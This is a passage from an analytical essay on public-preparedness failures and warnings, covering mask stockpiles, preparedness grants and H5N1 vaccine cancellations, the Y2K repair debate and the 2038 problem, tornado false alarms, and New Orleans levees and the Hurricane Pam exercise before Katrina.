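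The auditors identified a shortage of money as one cause. The stockpile's budget had been fairly flat since 2002, while Congress and HHS kept adding to its duties. It began as a store of supplies for chemical and biological attacks, then took on pandemic flu, hurricanes and Ebola. Its managers concentrated on products they could not buy quickly in an emergency. Hospitals bought masks every day, so it seemed safe to leave masks to the market.

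This rule was sensible for a local disaster, when suppliers elsewhere can fill the gap, but poor for a pandemic, when everyone needs masks at once. Hospitals and manufacturers kept as little stock as possible to save money. Many masks came from abroad, where governments could keep them for their own people.

Officials knew about this weakness. Federal reviews after the 2009 pandemic and the 2014 Ebola epidemic had stressed the need for domestic factories that could meet demand. In August 2019 HHS ran a four-day exercise called Crimson Contagion, which simulated an outbreak of a new bird flu and exposed the same problem. The report on the exercise came out in January 2020, too late to act on, but the earlier reviews had left officials plenty of time.

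Neglect was part of the failure. A committee of federal agencies was supposed to review the stockpile every year and recommend purchases. ASPR began a reorganisation in 2017, and the committee did not meet from 2018 to 2020. Managers therefore bought supplies based on a review from 2016. Its recommendations concentrated on anthrax, smallpox, influenza and similar threats, so an updated version might not have added masks.

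The mild pandemic of 2009 may have lowered the sense of urgency, but the auditors did not mention it as a reason for leaving masks out, and budget pressure and the focus on other threats explain most of what happened. HHS spent nearly $5 billion on stockpile products between 2015 and 2021, not counting COVID-19 money, mostly for anthrax and smallpox (HSToday's *HHS Should Address Strategic National Stockpile Requirements and Inventory Risks*). Before 2020 an N95 mask usually cost less than a dollar in bulk, so 100 million would have cost less than a sixth of the stockpile's annual budget of about $600 million. The government could have afforded this, even though it would have had to replace the masks about every five years as they expired.

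The masks would probably have helped, but only for a short time. Health officials estimated in early 2020 that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion N95 masks in a year. Replacing all the 2009 masks would have covered about 3 percent of that, but it would have given hospitals about eight times as many N95s from the stockpile during the worst weeks, while manufacturers were increasing production. This is one of the clearer cases of wasted time, although nobody knows how many infections the extra masks would have prevented.

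### Two shrinking grants

Most of the people who respond to an outbreak work for states, cities and hospitals. The federal government supports them mainly through two grant programs created in the years after the September 11 attacks. Public Health Emergency Preparedness pays for health department staff, laboratories and disease surveillance. The Hospital Preparedness Program pays groups of hospitals and other health services to plan and train together.

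The hospital grant has lost more than half its value in cash and almost three quarters after inflation.

| Fiscal year | Hospital Preparedness Program | In 2024 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | $498 million | about $850 million |
| 2009 | $362 million | about $530 million |
| 2010 | $391 million | about $560 million |
| 2018 | $227 million | about $280 million |
| 2024 | $240 million | $240 million |
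| 2026 | $240 million | about $230 million |

The cash figures up to 2018 come from *Public health prevention and emergency preparedness funding in the United States* (Sen-Crowe, McKenney and Elkbuli, 2020), and the later ones come from federal budget documents. The last column adjusts them for consumer prices. The health department grant fell by 30 percent over 18 years, according to Sen-Crowe and colleagues. Prices rose by more than 40 percent between 2002 and 2020, so the grant lost about half its real value. It paid out $654 million in 2024.

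Some of the fall is reasonable, because hospitals had to buy equipment and write their first plans in the early years. But the hospital grant never settled at a steady level. It fell by half in real terms between 2010 and 2018. Inflation has continued to reduce its value since then, which can happen without a vote to cut the grant if the cash amount stays the same.

Kaiser Health News and the Associated Press reported in 2020 that state and local health departments had lost at least 38,000 jobs since the 2008 recession. Falling state and local tax revenue caused many of these losses, so the federal grants explain only part of them. Departments therefore had fewer people to trace contacts and run testing sites when COVID-19 arrived.

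It is hard to tell how much readiness the country lost. HHS lists 15 capabilities that a public health system should have in an emergency and four for health care. One of these capabilities is testing for a new germ on a large scale. But GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2026) found that HHS does not collect information on whether states have them. States have to complete dozens of activities, including exercises and risk assessments, to receive the money. HHS can therefore check that a state held an exercise without knowing whether it could handle an outbreak.

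### Cancelled bird flu vaccines

H5N1 spread to American dairy cows in 2024 and began infecting farm workers. In July 2024 and January 2025, HHS promised the vaccine company Moderna a total of $766 million to develop mRNA vaccines against H5N1 and other flu viruses that might cause a pandemic. In May 2025, HHS cancelled the contract, including the government's right to buy doses. Moderna had just reported strong antibody responses from an early trial in about 300 adults.

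An HHS spokesman said that mRNA technology "remains under-tested" and accused the previous administration of concealing safety concerns. In August 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced the end of 22 mRNA projects. He argued that these vaccines do not protect well against upper airway infections such as COVID-19 and flu, and said the money would go to other types of vaccine. The cuts totaled about $500 million and affected work on flu vaccines, according to CIDRAP's *RNA vaccine funding cuts threaten decades of scientific progress*.

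Kennedy was partly right about infection, because protection against catching COVID-19 faded within months of vaccination. But a pandemic vaccine is most important for preventing deaths, and CIDRAP cites an estimate that COVID-19 vaccination saved 18 million lives in its first year. The claim that the technology is under-tested is even weaker, because hundreds of millions of people have received mRNA vaccines and researchers have closely monitored the vaccines' safety.

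HHS has backed another flu vaccine, BPL-1357, which contains whole, inactivated flu viruses. ASPR reports that it protected against a wide range of flu viruses in preclinical tests and that researchers have completed a first safety trial in people. A broad flu vaccine would be extremely valuable, but dropping mRNA, the faster method, before BPL-1357 is shown to work is a large gamble. The government aims to have pandemic flu vaccine ready within 12 weeks of a pandemic declaration, and mRNA is one of the most promising ways to meet that goal.

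Other federal research could not easily fill the gap. Chandrabhatla, Narahari and colleagues (2026), in *National Institutes of Health Funding for RNA Vaccine Research*, identified 178 active grants worth $1.65 billion, of which only six, worth $11 million, were for influenza alone. In December 2025, CEPI, the international vaccine funder, offered Moderna up to $54 million for a late-stage trial of its H5N1 vaccine. The vaccine may therefore survive, but the United States no longer has a contract to buy it.

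In 2025 officials reviewed the vaccine projects, gave reasons and ended them while H5N1 was still infecting animals and occasionally people. Their reasons concerned the vaccines, not the danger of a pandemic. This was a deliberate decision rather than neglect. When preparations are neglected, a committee stops meeting, a grant loses value to inflation or a mask expires, and no official has to defend the result. Guaranteed yearly funding would protect a forgotten programme, but it would do much less for one that the government has decided to oppose.

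### Bird flu and budgets in late 2026

The warning from H5N1 is still current. American authorities reported 76 human infections with H5 viruses between April 2024 and late November 2026, according to Avian Flu Diary's *ECDC Update & Risk Assessment* (2026), which reproduces a European assessment. Five of the infections were in Washington and Oregon in October and November 2026, and one of those five patients died. Most of the 76 had worked with infected cows or poultry. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has found no spread between people in the United States and rates the risk to the public as low (CDC's *H5 Bird Flu Update* (2026)).

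The low risk rating depends on someone noticing if the virus changes, and the United States is monitoring it less closely. Millstein (2026) reports in *Bird Flu Spreads Amid Worrying Cuts to Federal Agency Oversight* that the agriculture department has relaxed its requirements for testing dairy cows and that the CDC has lost almost a third of its staff. The European assessment noted that authorities had released no details of how the latest patient in Oregon caught the virus.

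Federal officials still describe pandemic flu as a major threat. In its July 2026 plan, ASPR estimated that the government needed $15.65 billion for pandemic flu over five years, more than for any other single threat. ASPR's flu budget of $308 million a year would cover about a tenth of that. The real gap is smaller, because other agencies also spend money on flu and officials estimated what they would like to buy without weighing competing priorities. Prashant Yadav, a health supply expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, complained that the plan offers no cohesive strategy, according to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*.

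The White House and Congress have disagreed over preparedness funding. The president's 2026 budget asked for $750 million for the stockpile, and Congress provided $1 billion. The White House has called the hospital grant wasteful, and in 2025 HHS released most of that year's money nearly three months late (Healthbeat's *White House calls this 9/11-era fund wasteful* (2025)). Congress kept the grant at $240 million for 2026.

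The president's proposed 2027 budget would end the hospital grant and the Medical Reserve Corps, a network of more than 260,000 health volunteers that costs about $6 million a year. It would cut the CDC's core funding from $9.2 billion to $5.5 billion, although some of the agency's programmes would move to other agencies (Congressional Research Service (2026)). The pandemic flu budget would stay at $308 million.

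## The Year 2000 computer problem and what people concluded from it

Funding for bird flu shrank while the virus was still spreading, but governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars preparing for the Year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, ahead of a known deadline. January 1, 2000 then passed with very little trouble. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked, and others that the danger had never been serious.

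### The fault and the repairs

From the 1960s, programmers commonly stored a year as two digits, so 1988 became 88. Computer storage was very expensive, and few programmers expected their programs to be used for decades. The shortcut works as long as every date falls in the same century.

Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, repeats a story that the British retailer Marks and Spencer rejected a delivery of tinned meat in the late 1980s. If the year was 1988 and the tins would keep until 2000, they had 2000 − 1988 = 12 years left. But a computer that stored only the last two digits of each year would calculate 00 − 88 = −88 and treat the meat as 88 years out of date. Computers did similar sums to work out people's ages, the interest on loans and when a machine needed servicing.

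The most reliable way to fix a program was to rewrite every year with four digits, but programs that exchanged dates all had to change together. A cheaper method, called windowing, was to program the computer to read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, for example, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. Many organisations replaced the whole system instead. They all first had to find every program and device that used dates, and many had never made a list. One oil company had more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms.

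*Reflection on Y2K* (Young, 2000) cites cost estimates of $8.34 billion for the US government and about $300 billion worldwide. Worldwide totals are very rough, and another common figure, $500 billion, came from a Newsweek journalist. American government and business together spent about $100 billion, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). Young, who managed Y2K projects for most of three years, found that testing often took between 50 and 80 percent of the effort.

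### What failed in January 2000

Computers failed in many places, mostly in small ways. A video shop in New York State billed a customer $91,250 for renting a film for 100 years. About 900 families in South Korea lost their heating. Some Medicare payments were late, and some credit card companies charged people twice. The Pentagon could not process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours because of a faulty repair, not the original fault.

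In one of the most serious failures, a computer system in nine British hospitals began to miscalculate pregnant women's dates of birth, and more than 150 women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. Some women at high risk were told they needed no further testing. The error came to light only later, after a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition.

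Umpleby (2001), in *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly*, reported on a conference of Y2K managers in late January 2000. Of the failures the managers discussed, 80 percent were insignificant, 16 percent caused brief interruptions to a service and 4 percent caused significant interruptions. Umpleby did not give the total number of failures.

Many failures went unreported because companies and governments had no reason to publicise them. The Senate Special Committee noted that 32 countries had reported no incidents to an international monitoring centre, although reliable news services had found many in those countries. The unreported failures were probably mostly minor, since a government could hardly have hidden a national power failure.

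### The case that most of the money was wasted

In *The Y2K scare*, the Australian economist Quiggin (2005) argued that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K had been wasted. He had said publicly in 1999 that the danger was overstated. He accepted that a few systems, such as an aircraft's navigation computer, must never stop. For nearly everything else he recommended "fix on failure", or waiting for a program to go wrong and then repairing it. Organisations already dealt with most software faults this way.

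His main evidence is that places that did little fared about as well as places that did a lot. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999. Months before the date change, its head estimated that only 15 percent of Italians knew what the bug was. A British group, Taskforce 2000, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks. Italy had no serious trouble, and the small businesses and schools that had made no repairs had few problems.

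Quiggin also argued that the authorities could have known this by mid-1999. Many organisations had already started their 2000 financial year, and their software was handling dates in 2000. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35 percent of failures would occur during 1999, which implies about twice as many in 2000. Nobody had reported a critical failure in 1999, so by that ratio there would be none in 2000 either.

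This argument is weaker than the one about Italy. Accounting software works with future dates, but a machine that reacts only to the current date would not have failed until January. Companies were also hiding their problems. In surveys before the date change, over 70 percent said they had already had Y2K glitches. Much of the money had also been spent by mid-1999. American organisations had spent 61 percent of their estimated Y2K budgets by October 1998, according to consultants' figures in the Senate committee's first report, *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*.

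### The replies

One explanation for Italy's good result is that other people had repaired its computers. The Conversation argued that organisations that prepared also protected those that did not, because software companies sent the same patches to customers everywhere. When Italy's Y2K coordinator began checking with the main utilities, they told him, "It's been fixed." Umpleby explains that multinational companies had been working with the utilities, apparently without telling the government.

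Quiggin replied that, according to the official account, people had to check vast numbers of individual devices, which a shared patch could not do. He added that if copying worked so well, Australia should have copied too. That is a fair criticism of the number of countries that paid for a full search, but somebody had to write the patches first, and patches could not repair software that a bank or ministry had written for itself.

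One explanation for why countries that seemed to ignore the problem had little trouble is that they were less computerised and so had less to lose. Quiggin accepted this for very poor countries but called it absurd for Italy, where computers were widely used. Spending figures suggest instead that Italy had not ignored the problem.

| Country | Gartner's forecast of organisations with a critical failure | Y2K spending per phone line, 1999 |
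|---|---|---|
| United States | 15% | $195 |
| Italy | 33% | $97 |
| Venezuela | 50% | $38 |

The forecasts come from the Senate committee's first report, and Thomas quotes the spending figures. Phone lines only roughly indicate how many computer systems a country had, but Italy spent half as much per line as the United States, so it is a poor example of an unprepared country. Other countries fit Quiggin's argument better. Spending per line ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, yet the United Nations-sponsored International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) found no serious disruption to critical services in any country.

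Countries that started late could also do the same work for less. In 1996 repairs to large business programs cost an estimated $1 to $2 per line of code, and experts expected more than $4 by 1998, but the cost fell to a few cents as automatic repair tools improved, according to the International Y2K Cooperation Center. Late starters also learned which equipment was safe to ignore. In Young's experience, however, the tools usually fell short of expectations and contractors' prices kept rising. Still, cheaper repairs help explain how some countries managed with low spending. They also support part of Quiggin's case, because some of the organisations that paid early prices could have waited, although the tools might not have existed if all of them had.

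Small businesses are the hardest case for defenders of the spending. The US President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion suggested that small firms had fixed their problems quickly without reporting them. Quiggin pointed out that this is what "fix on failure" means. But that approach works only if someone notices the failure. The British hospital computers kept producing results that looked normal, and repairing the software afterwards could not undo the harm.

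### Why nobody knows how much was wasted

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Tests before 2000 showed that the fault was real. In 1997 Chrysler set the clocks at one of its car plants forward to 31 December 1999, and the security system stopped anyone from entering or leaving. When a Swedish nuclear plant tried a similar test in 1998, its computers shut down the reactor. Quiggin agrees in *Y2K*, written 25 years after the date change, that repairing critical systems was important.

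Defenders also admit that people exaggerated the danger. Thomas, who ran international Y2K consulting at the accounting firm Deloitte for several years, concedes that consultants and suppliers did so partly to win business. The worst predictions involved computer chips built into equipment such as lifts and power stations. In early 1999 experts expected 2 to 3 percent of these chips to fail. By the end of the year, testing had cut the estimate to 0.001 percent.

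Kraft's experience supports both sides. The food company tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates and about three of those had a fault. Kraft considered every controller critical to food safety and could not know which ones were faulty without testing them all, though in hindsight about 829 of the tests could be called unnecessary.

The main open question is what share of the money was wasted. In January 2000 the research firm IDC put worldwide overspending at $66 billion to $76 billion, according to Computerworld's *Did IS Spend Too Much on Y2K Bug Fix?*. That is a little over a fifth of the $320 billion IDC estimated for total spending. Leon Kappelman, an information systems professor who had worked on Y2K committees, told Slate in 2009 that 80 to 90 percent of the money was well spent. Quiggin said "most" of it was wasted. These are all informed guesses. Nobody seems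 to have taken a sample of repairs and worked out how many prevented a failure that mattered.

The organisations best placed to evaluate the Y2K spending closed almost at once. The Senate committee disbanded on 29 February 2000, the day it issued its final report. It judged that the spending had been necessary, but relied on what witnesses had told it before the date change. The International Y2K Cooperation Center was due to close on 1 March. Australia's government produced a 17-page report that did not compare the costs and benefits of a national effort estimated to have cost A$12 billion.

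Few people had a reason to ask for further evaluation of the repairs. Nearly everyone in authority had supported them, as Quiggin noted, so an unfavourable evaluation would have been embarrassing. Slate suggested that people who had worried about Y2K were embarrassed too and preferred to forget it. Researchers would also have needed records of which systems each organisation had repaired and reports of small failures that companies had kept to themselves, and both would have been hard to find.

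### The preparedness paradox

The preparedness paradox makes the dispute over Y2K hard to settle. January 2000 would have been quiet whether programmers had found and repaired every dangerous fault or there had never been any, so the quiet is weak evidence for either explanation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the danger was serious. If it was serious and the repairs were good, they give a quiet January a 90 percent chance. If the danger was exaggerated, they are certain January will be quiet. After a quiet January, they should lower the chance that the danger was serious only from 50 to 47 percent. Now suppose they look instead at an organisation that made no repairs, and give it a 20 percent chance of escaping trouble if the danger was serious. If it does escape, they should lower the chance from 50 to 17 percent. Escaping trouble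 without repairs is much stronger evidence that the danger was exaggerated, which is why so much of the Y2K dispute concerns Italy and small businesses.

People who prevent a disaster may get no credit for it, and the next group asking for money may meet more scepticism. Young described the Year 2000 work as "all guts, no glory if we succeeded". But people who exaggerate a danger can also claim that their work prevented it. Quiggin observed that officials who recommended full repairs took little personal risk, because they could credit the repairs if little went wrong in January. An official who recommended fixing systems only when they failed would have saved some money, but would have been blamed for any serious breakdown. In the United States, the threat of lawsuits made this imbalance worse.

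So anyone who uses the paradox to defend expensive preparations needs separate evidence that the danger was real, and the best time to collect it is before the repairs. Chrysler's test, for example, showed what an unrepaired plant would do. But tests can also mislead. The International Y2K Cooperation Center found that a "failure" in power or telephone equipment often meant that managers received wrong information, not that the service stopped. A useful test has to show both that the fault exists and what harm it would cause. The same difficulty arises in the dispute over whether people exaggerated the danger of AI hacking in 2026.

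### Why a fixed date helped

Programmers had known about the fault since at least the 1980s, but most organisations put off repairs until the late 1990s. A British survey in May 1995 found that 70 percent of computer managers were fully aware of the problem, compared with 15 percent of senior managers. Only 8 percent of organisations had done a full audit. Umpleby noted that companies could have made many of the repairs cheaply during normal upgrades. Yet some were still writing new software with two-digit years in 1999.

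The fixed date therefore limited the delay, though it did not prevent years of it. The deadline of 1 January 2000 could not move, so a company that had done nothing about Y2K by the end of 1998 knew it had one year left, whereas nobody knows when the next pandemic will come. The date was also the same for everyone, so customers, suppliers and governments could ask each other whether they would be ready in time.

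The date gave outsiders a deadline they could enforce. By 1997 most audit firms had written to clients warning that auditors might not approve their accounts without proof that their critical systems would work. Visa prepared to fine banks whose machines rejected cards that expired in 2000. Some companies acted only after their directors learned that they could be personally liable. The work usually cost less than 1 percent of a company's operating revenue, so managers could often start before anyone had approved a budget.

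Y2K was also a job people could finish. A repaired program needs little further spending on the same fault, whereas a mask stockpile or a trained workforce needs continued funding.

For critical systems, the response to Y2K met all four tests of a warning well used. People knew how to repair the fault, had the means, did the work, and almost certainly prevented some serious failures. For much of the rest, such as office equipment and small firms' computers, the response met only the first three tests. People heeded the warning there too, but the repairs probably prevented little harm, so the money spent on them was probably wasted.

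### Whether false alarms weaken later responses

Many people remember Y2K as a false alarm. Thomas complained that critics use it as a reason to ignore experts on other threats, including climate change. It is hard to tell whether Y2K made anyone less willing to prepare for something else, just as it is hard to isolate the effect of the mild 2009 influenza pandemic. The data on tornado warnings are better, because forecasters issue many of them and about three quarters are false alarms.

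Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, tested whether tornadoes in the United States from 1986 to 2004 did more harm in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. With other factors held constant, a one-standard-deviation rise in the false-alarm ratio, a typical difference between areas, was associated with 12 to 29 percent more expected deaths and 14 to 32 percent more injuries. The result held when they measured false alarms over different areas and periods.

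These effects are large. But Simmons and Sutter could not see whether people had ignored the warnings, so something else about areas with many false alarms may have caused some of the deaths.

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed people within a month of a tornado warning. The false-alarm ratio in a person's county predicted whether they had taken protective action, but not how common they thought false alarms were. It is unclear how less reliable local warnings could have made people distrust them if people did not know they were less reliable.

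A later study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), surveyed 4,162 adults in the southeastern United States in 2016 and matched their postcodes to five years of warning records. Neither the county's false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act. This may be because people who pay close attention to warnings both notice more false alarms and take more precautions.

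This study has weaknesses too, because it relied on what people remembered doing and almost all of its counties had high false-alarm ratios. For about 30 percent of the people surveyed, every local warning in the five years had been false. The effect of false alarms is hard to detect when nearly everyone has had many of them. Simmons and Sutter had more variation to work with and counted deaths, so their result still deserves some weight. False alarms probably do make people stop listening to warnings in some places, but not as a general rule.

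People can lose trust in warnings when one source is repeatedly wrong. In the town of Carnation, where a warning siren had gone off by mistake several times, a resident told Nautilus that she would now wait to see whether an alarm was real. Y2K was a single event, and later warnings about other dangers came from different people. The tornado evidence therefore gives little reason to think that Y2K did much damage to public trust in warnings generally.

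### The 2038 problem

The next large date problem will show whether people remember Y2K as a fault worth repairing. Many computer systems store the time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970, using 32 binary digits, one of which marks whether the number is positive or negative. The largest number that fits is 2,147,483,647. The count will reach it on 19 January 2038, and one second later the date in an unrepaired program will jump back to December 1901.

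The usual solution is to store the count in 64 binary digits, enough for about 290 billion years. Most new computers and phones already do this. Linux, the operating system that runs most servers and many smaller devices, has supported these longer counts on older types of processor since 2020. Debian 13, a widely used version of Linux released in August 2025, uses them on every type of processor it supports except one old Intel design.

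In 2000 the Senate Special Committee expected few problems in 2038, partly because Y2K had made programmers more aware of date problems. That looks right for new software, but risk remains, mainly in old equipment, such as industrial controllers that nobody has updated, and in databases and files that still store dates in 32 bits. Some failures will come before 2038 because some software calculates dates years ahead. For example, software that schedules payments on a 30-year mortgage signed in 2008 has to handle dates in 2038.

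Some of the Y2K repairs will also expire. A program that reads the years 00 to 50 as 2000 to 2050 will get the date wrong in 2051, and some programmers chose earlier cut-off years. Thomas warned that no one knows how many of these programs are still running. To find them, organisations will need the kind of inventory that took many companies months to compile in the 1990s.

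## Levees and Hurricane Katrina in New Orleans

Fixing a Y2K fault removed it for good, but a levee, a bank or wall that holds back water, stops floods only up to a certain height. A larger flood can still cover the land behind it. In New Orleans, governments spent four decades helping people build on land behind levees.

### Building after Hurricane Betsy

Hurricane Betsy destroyed 27,000 houses in 1965 and displaced more than 300,000 people. *Reconstruction of New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina* (Kates, Colten and colleagues, 2006) counts 27 major river floods and hurricanes in the city's 288-year history, or about one every 11 years. The usual response was to rebuild, often over a larger area, and to raise the levees enough to withstand the last storm.

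After Hurricane Betsy, the federal government paid for a much larger levee system, which doubled the protected area. Its planners had to show that the benefits would justify the cost. Raymond Burby, who studied land use and disasters, examined their figures in 2006. *New Orleans, Louisiana, and Resilience after Katrina* (Beatley, 2009) quotes his finding that only 21 percent of the benefits would come from protecting existing property and the other 79 percent from new development that the levees would make possible. Burby called the result the "safe development paradox": making a dangerous place safer encourages people to build there, which can increase the losses when protection fails.

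Counting future houses as a benefit made some sense, because dry land near a city is valuable and people lived on it for decades. But those houses also raise the cost of any flood that gets past the levee. Local government did little to limit that cost. According to Burby, the last city plan before Katrina did not mention the flood hazard.

The levees also made storms more dangerous by keeping the Mississippi's sediment out of the coastal wetlands, which weaken a storm surge before it reaches the city. Beatley cites an estimate that the delta has lost about 4,800 square kilometres of coastal land since the 1930s, although dams, shipping channels and oil company canals also contributed.

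### The levee effect

Geographers usually trace the idea of the levee effect to Gilbert White. In his 1945 dissertation, *Human Adjustment to Floods*, White argued that floods are natural but losses depend largely on where people choose to build. A levee makes land more attractive to builders and lenders because it stops the small, frequent floods.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a town has a 10 percent chance each year of a small flood that does $30 million of damage. It also has a 0.5 percent chance of a large flood that does $400 million. The expected yearly damage is 0.10 × $30 million + 0.005 × $400 million = $5 million. A levee that stops every small flood but no large one changes the figures as follows:

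| Situation | Damage in a large flood | Expected yearly damage |
|---|---|---|
| No levee | $400 million | $5 million |
| Levee, no new building | $400 million | $2 million |
| Levee, property doubles | $800 million | $4 million |
| Levee, property triples | $1,200 million | $6 million |

If property doubles, the town loses two thirds of what the levee would have saved, but its expected damage is still lower than before. The levee raises expected damage only if property grows to more than two and a half times its original value. Less growth would be needed if the floodwater were deeper. In New Orleans, much of which lies in a bowl below sea level, levees also trap water once it gets in. If that made a large flood 50% more destructive, doubling the property would be enough to raise expected damage to $6 million.

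The example leaves out the cost of the levee and the value of the extra land. It also assumes that the new houses would otherwise have been built somewhere safe. Its most reliable result is that losses become rarer and larger. A town can recover from $30 million of damage about every ten years much more easily than from $800 million at once.

Rarer floods are also easier to forget. The levee raises this town's chance of going forty years without a flood from about 1 percent to about 82 percent. In 2013 the hydrologist Giuliano Di Baldassarre and colleagues included forgetting in a mathematical model of a town beside a river. In the model, memory of flooding jumps after each damaging flood and then fades by a constant proportion each year. People stay away from the river while memory is strong and build closer as it fades. If memory faded by 5 percent a year, another invented figure, 60 percent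 would remain after ten years but only 13 percent after forty.

In the model, towns that rely on high levees go long periods without flooding, build a lot, and occasionally suffer a disaster. Towns without levees flood more often but keep more of their property away from the water. The model is deliberately simple, so it shows how forgetting could produce a disaster but not how much forgetting matters in a real city. How much forgetting matters is also an open question for AI safeguards that keep harm out of sight.

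New Orleans only partly fits the model. Forgetting may explain some of the building, but governments also planned for new houses and made building them profitable. Federal planners were counting on those houses soon after Hurricane Betsy, when the flood was still a recent memory. Residents had not forgotten the danger by 2005 either, since as many as a million people in the area may have left before Katrina.

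The effect of levees on the pace of building is hard to measure because governments tend to put them where they already expect growth. The population of New Orleans fell by 23 percent between 1960 and 2000, even as the city spread into low-lying land to the east and north, according to Brookings' *Vacant properties in New Orleans* (2025). Vacancies in its historic neighbourhoods rose sharply. Within the city limits, then, the levees helped people move to more dangerous ground without attracting more people overall. Better drainage, federal flood insurance and the departure of white residents for newer areas also contributed to this shift.

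Most of a stronger, $14.6 billion levee system built after Katrina was complete by 2012, but New Orleans's population has not grown since, according to Frank (2025), in *Shrinking post-Katrina levees need $1B in upgrades*. The damage from Katrina and the difficulty of getting wind insurance may have outweighed any appeal of the new levees.

Levees reduce ordinary losses. *The Hidden Value of Soft Infrastructure for Urban Flood Adaptation* (2026) estimates the reduction in American metropolitan areas at up to $20,000 per policyholder. A levee effect is still possible, because each household can become safer while the city as a whole has more to lose. In the example above, where the amount of property doubles, expected damage per house falls by 60 percent but damage in the worst year doubles.

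### Hurricane Pam

In September 1998, Hurricane Georges was heading for Louisiana but turned away at the last moment. State and federal officials met the following year to work out what would have happened otherwise. They concluded that a slow Category 3 hurricane, in the middle of the five-category scale, would be enough to cause a catastrophe. In August 2000, Louisiana asked the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to fund a response plan but got no answer at the time, according to *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the US Senate homeland security committee's report on Katrina.

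A new FEMA director took up the idea in 2001, but budget problems, disputes over the scope of the work and the transfer of staff to homeland security slowed it. Money to develop the plan itself arrived only in March 2004. Emergency planners normally write a plan and then test it in an exercise, but these planners had only about six weeks, so they held the exercise first and used it to write the plan.

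More than 300 people met in Baton Rouge in July 2004 to work through an imaginary storm called Hurricane Pam. FEMA's *Hurricane Pam Exercise Concludes* (2004) describes 120-mile-an-hour winds, a storm surge that topped the levees, and at least 500,000 destroyed buildings. The scenario predicted 67,000 deaths, between 200,000 and 300,000 people needing evacuation after the storm, and hospital generators running out of fuel. Within two weeks, a contractor had turned the results into a 120-page draft plan.

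The exercise did not cover evacuation before the storm. FEMA had called the original proposal too expensive, so state officials cut six topics, including evacuation. Susan Collins, who chaired the Senate committee, blamed the lack of money (Government Executive, *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill*, 2006). Witnesses told the committee that other studies and plans already covered evacuation, and that almost nobody had planned for the aftermath. Leaving out evacuation to save money made sense only if the existing evacuation plans worked. FEMA had published a study in 2002 showing that about 100,000 people in the area had no transport.

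FEMA postponed a follow-up session in September 2004 because it could not find $15,000 for travel expenses. The Senate committee criticised Louisiana for failing to consider paying the expenses itself. The next workshop was in late July 2005, a year after the exercise. Participants agreed that agencies should have 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in position 50 hours before a storm, but judged that planning for buses and passengers was less than 10 percent done. New Orleans had reserved buses but did not have enough qualified drivers. A medical workshop ended on 24 August, five days before Katrina struck, without a solution for evacuating patients from flooded hospitals.

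### What Katrina did

Walls along three canals failed within hours of Katrina's arrival on 29 August 2005. Water covered about 80 percent of the city and was five metres deep in places. Kates and colleagues report an estimated 1,570 deaths in Louisiana, mostly of New Orleans residents, and put the city's losses at $40 billion to $50 billion. The storm and flood damaged more than 134,000 homes, about 70 percent of the occupied homes in the city.

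The Pam scenario projected 67,000 deaths, more than forty times the actual number, even though it assumed that more than a million people would leave beforehand. But it correctly predicted the flooding, the stranded residents, the overwhelmed local agencies and the trapped hospital patients. Those predictions were good reasons to arrange buses, even for someone who doubted the projected death toll.

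Even unfinished, the plan helped rescue crews save thousands of people. The crews followed its method of taking people to the nearest dry ground, from which others were supposed to drive them to medical centres and shelters. But too few vehicles came, and many people spent days on dry ground without food or water.

### Weak walls, missing buses and low ground

Kousky and Zeckhauser listed three possible reasons for the levee failures: protection designed only for a Category 3 hurricane, flawed design and poor construction. The Army Corps of Engineers, the federal agency that built the system, later found that walls on two of the canals had given way before the water reached their tops. In the Pam scenario, by contrast, water flowed over the levees. Stronger walls were affordable and would have kept much of the city drier. But the officials who relied on the walls apparently did not know how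 weak they were, so this part of the disaster fails the first of the four tests and was mainly an engineering failure rather than an unused warning. The decades of disputes between local and federal authorities that delayed the system are harder to excuse.

The failure to arrange buses is a much clearer example of a wasted warning. Officials knew that tens of thousands of people would need transport and had buses they could use, but did not finish arranging them. With 50 seats each, 600 buses could have carried 30,000 people in one trip. Using them would have shortened the wait for people stranded after the storm, and sending them beforehand would probably have saved more lives. Nobody knows how many, because about a quarter of the city's residents stayed and some of them were unwilling to leave.

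The housing also meets all four tests, over a much longer warning period. Hurricanes had flooded or badly damaged the low-lying districts near the lake in 1915 and 1947, and Hurricane Betsy was another warning in 1965. Governments could have kept new houses off the lowest land or required builders to raise them, and either measure would have reduced the damage in 2005. Keeping houses off the land would have deprived families of homes they wanted and the city of taxpayers. Raising the floors would have let people live there, but would not have been enough where the water was five metres deep.

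Inattention explains the failure to arrange evacuation buses better than it explains the new houses built behind the levees. The agency that could not find $15,000 for travel had not decided that evacuation was unimportant, but the federal government had included the new houses in its justification for the levees from the start.

### The rebuilt system in 2025 and 2026

The new system includes 350 miles of levees and walls and a 1.8-mile surge barrier. It has to withstand a storm surge with a 1 percent chance of occurring in any year. Congress chose this level because the area needed it to qualify for federal flood insurance. Engineers had also considered protection against a surge with a 0.5 percent yearly chance, but the Bush administration balked at the price, a local official told Frank.

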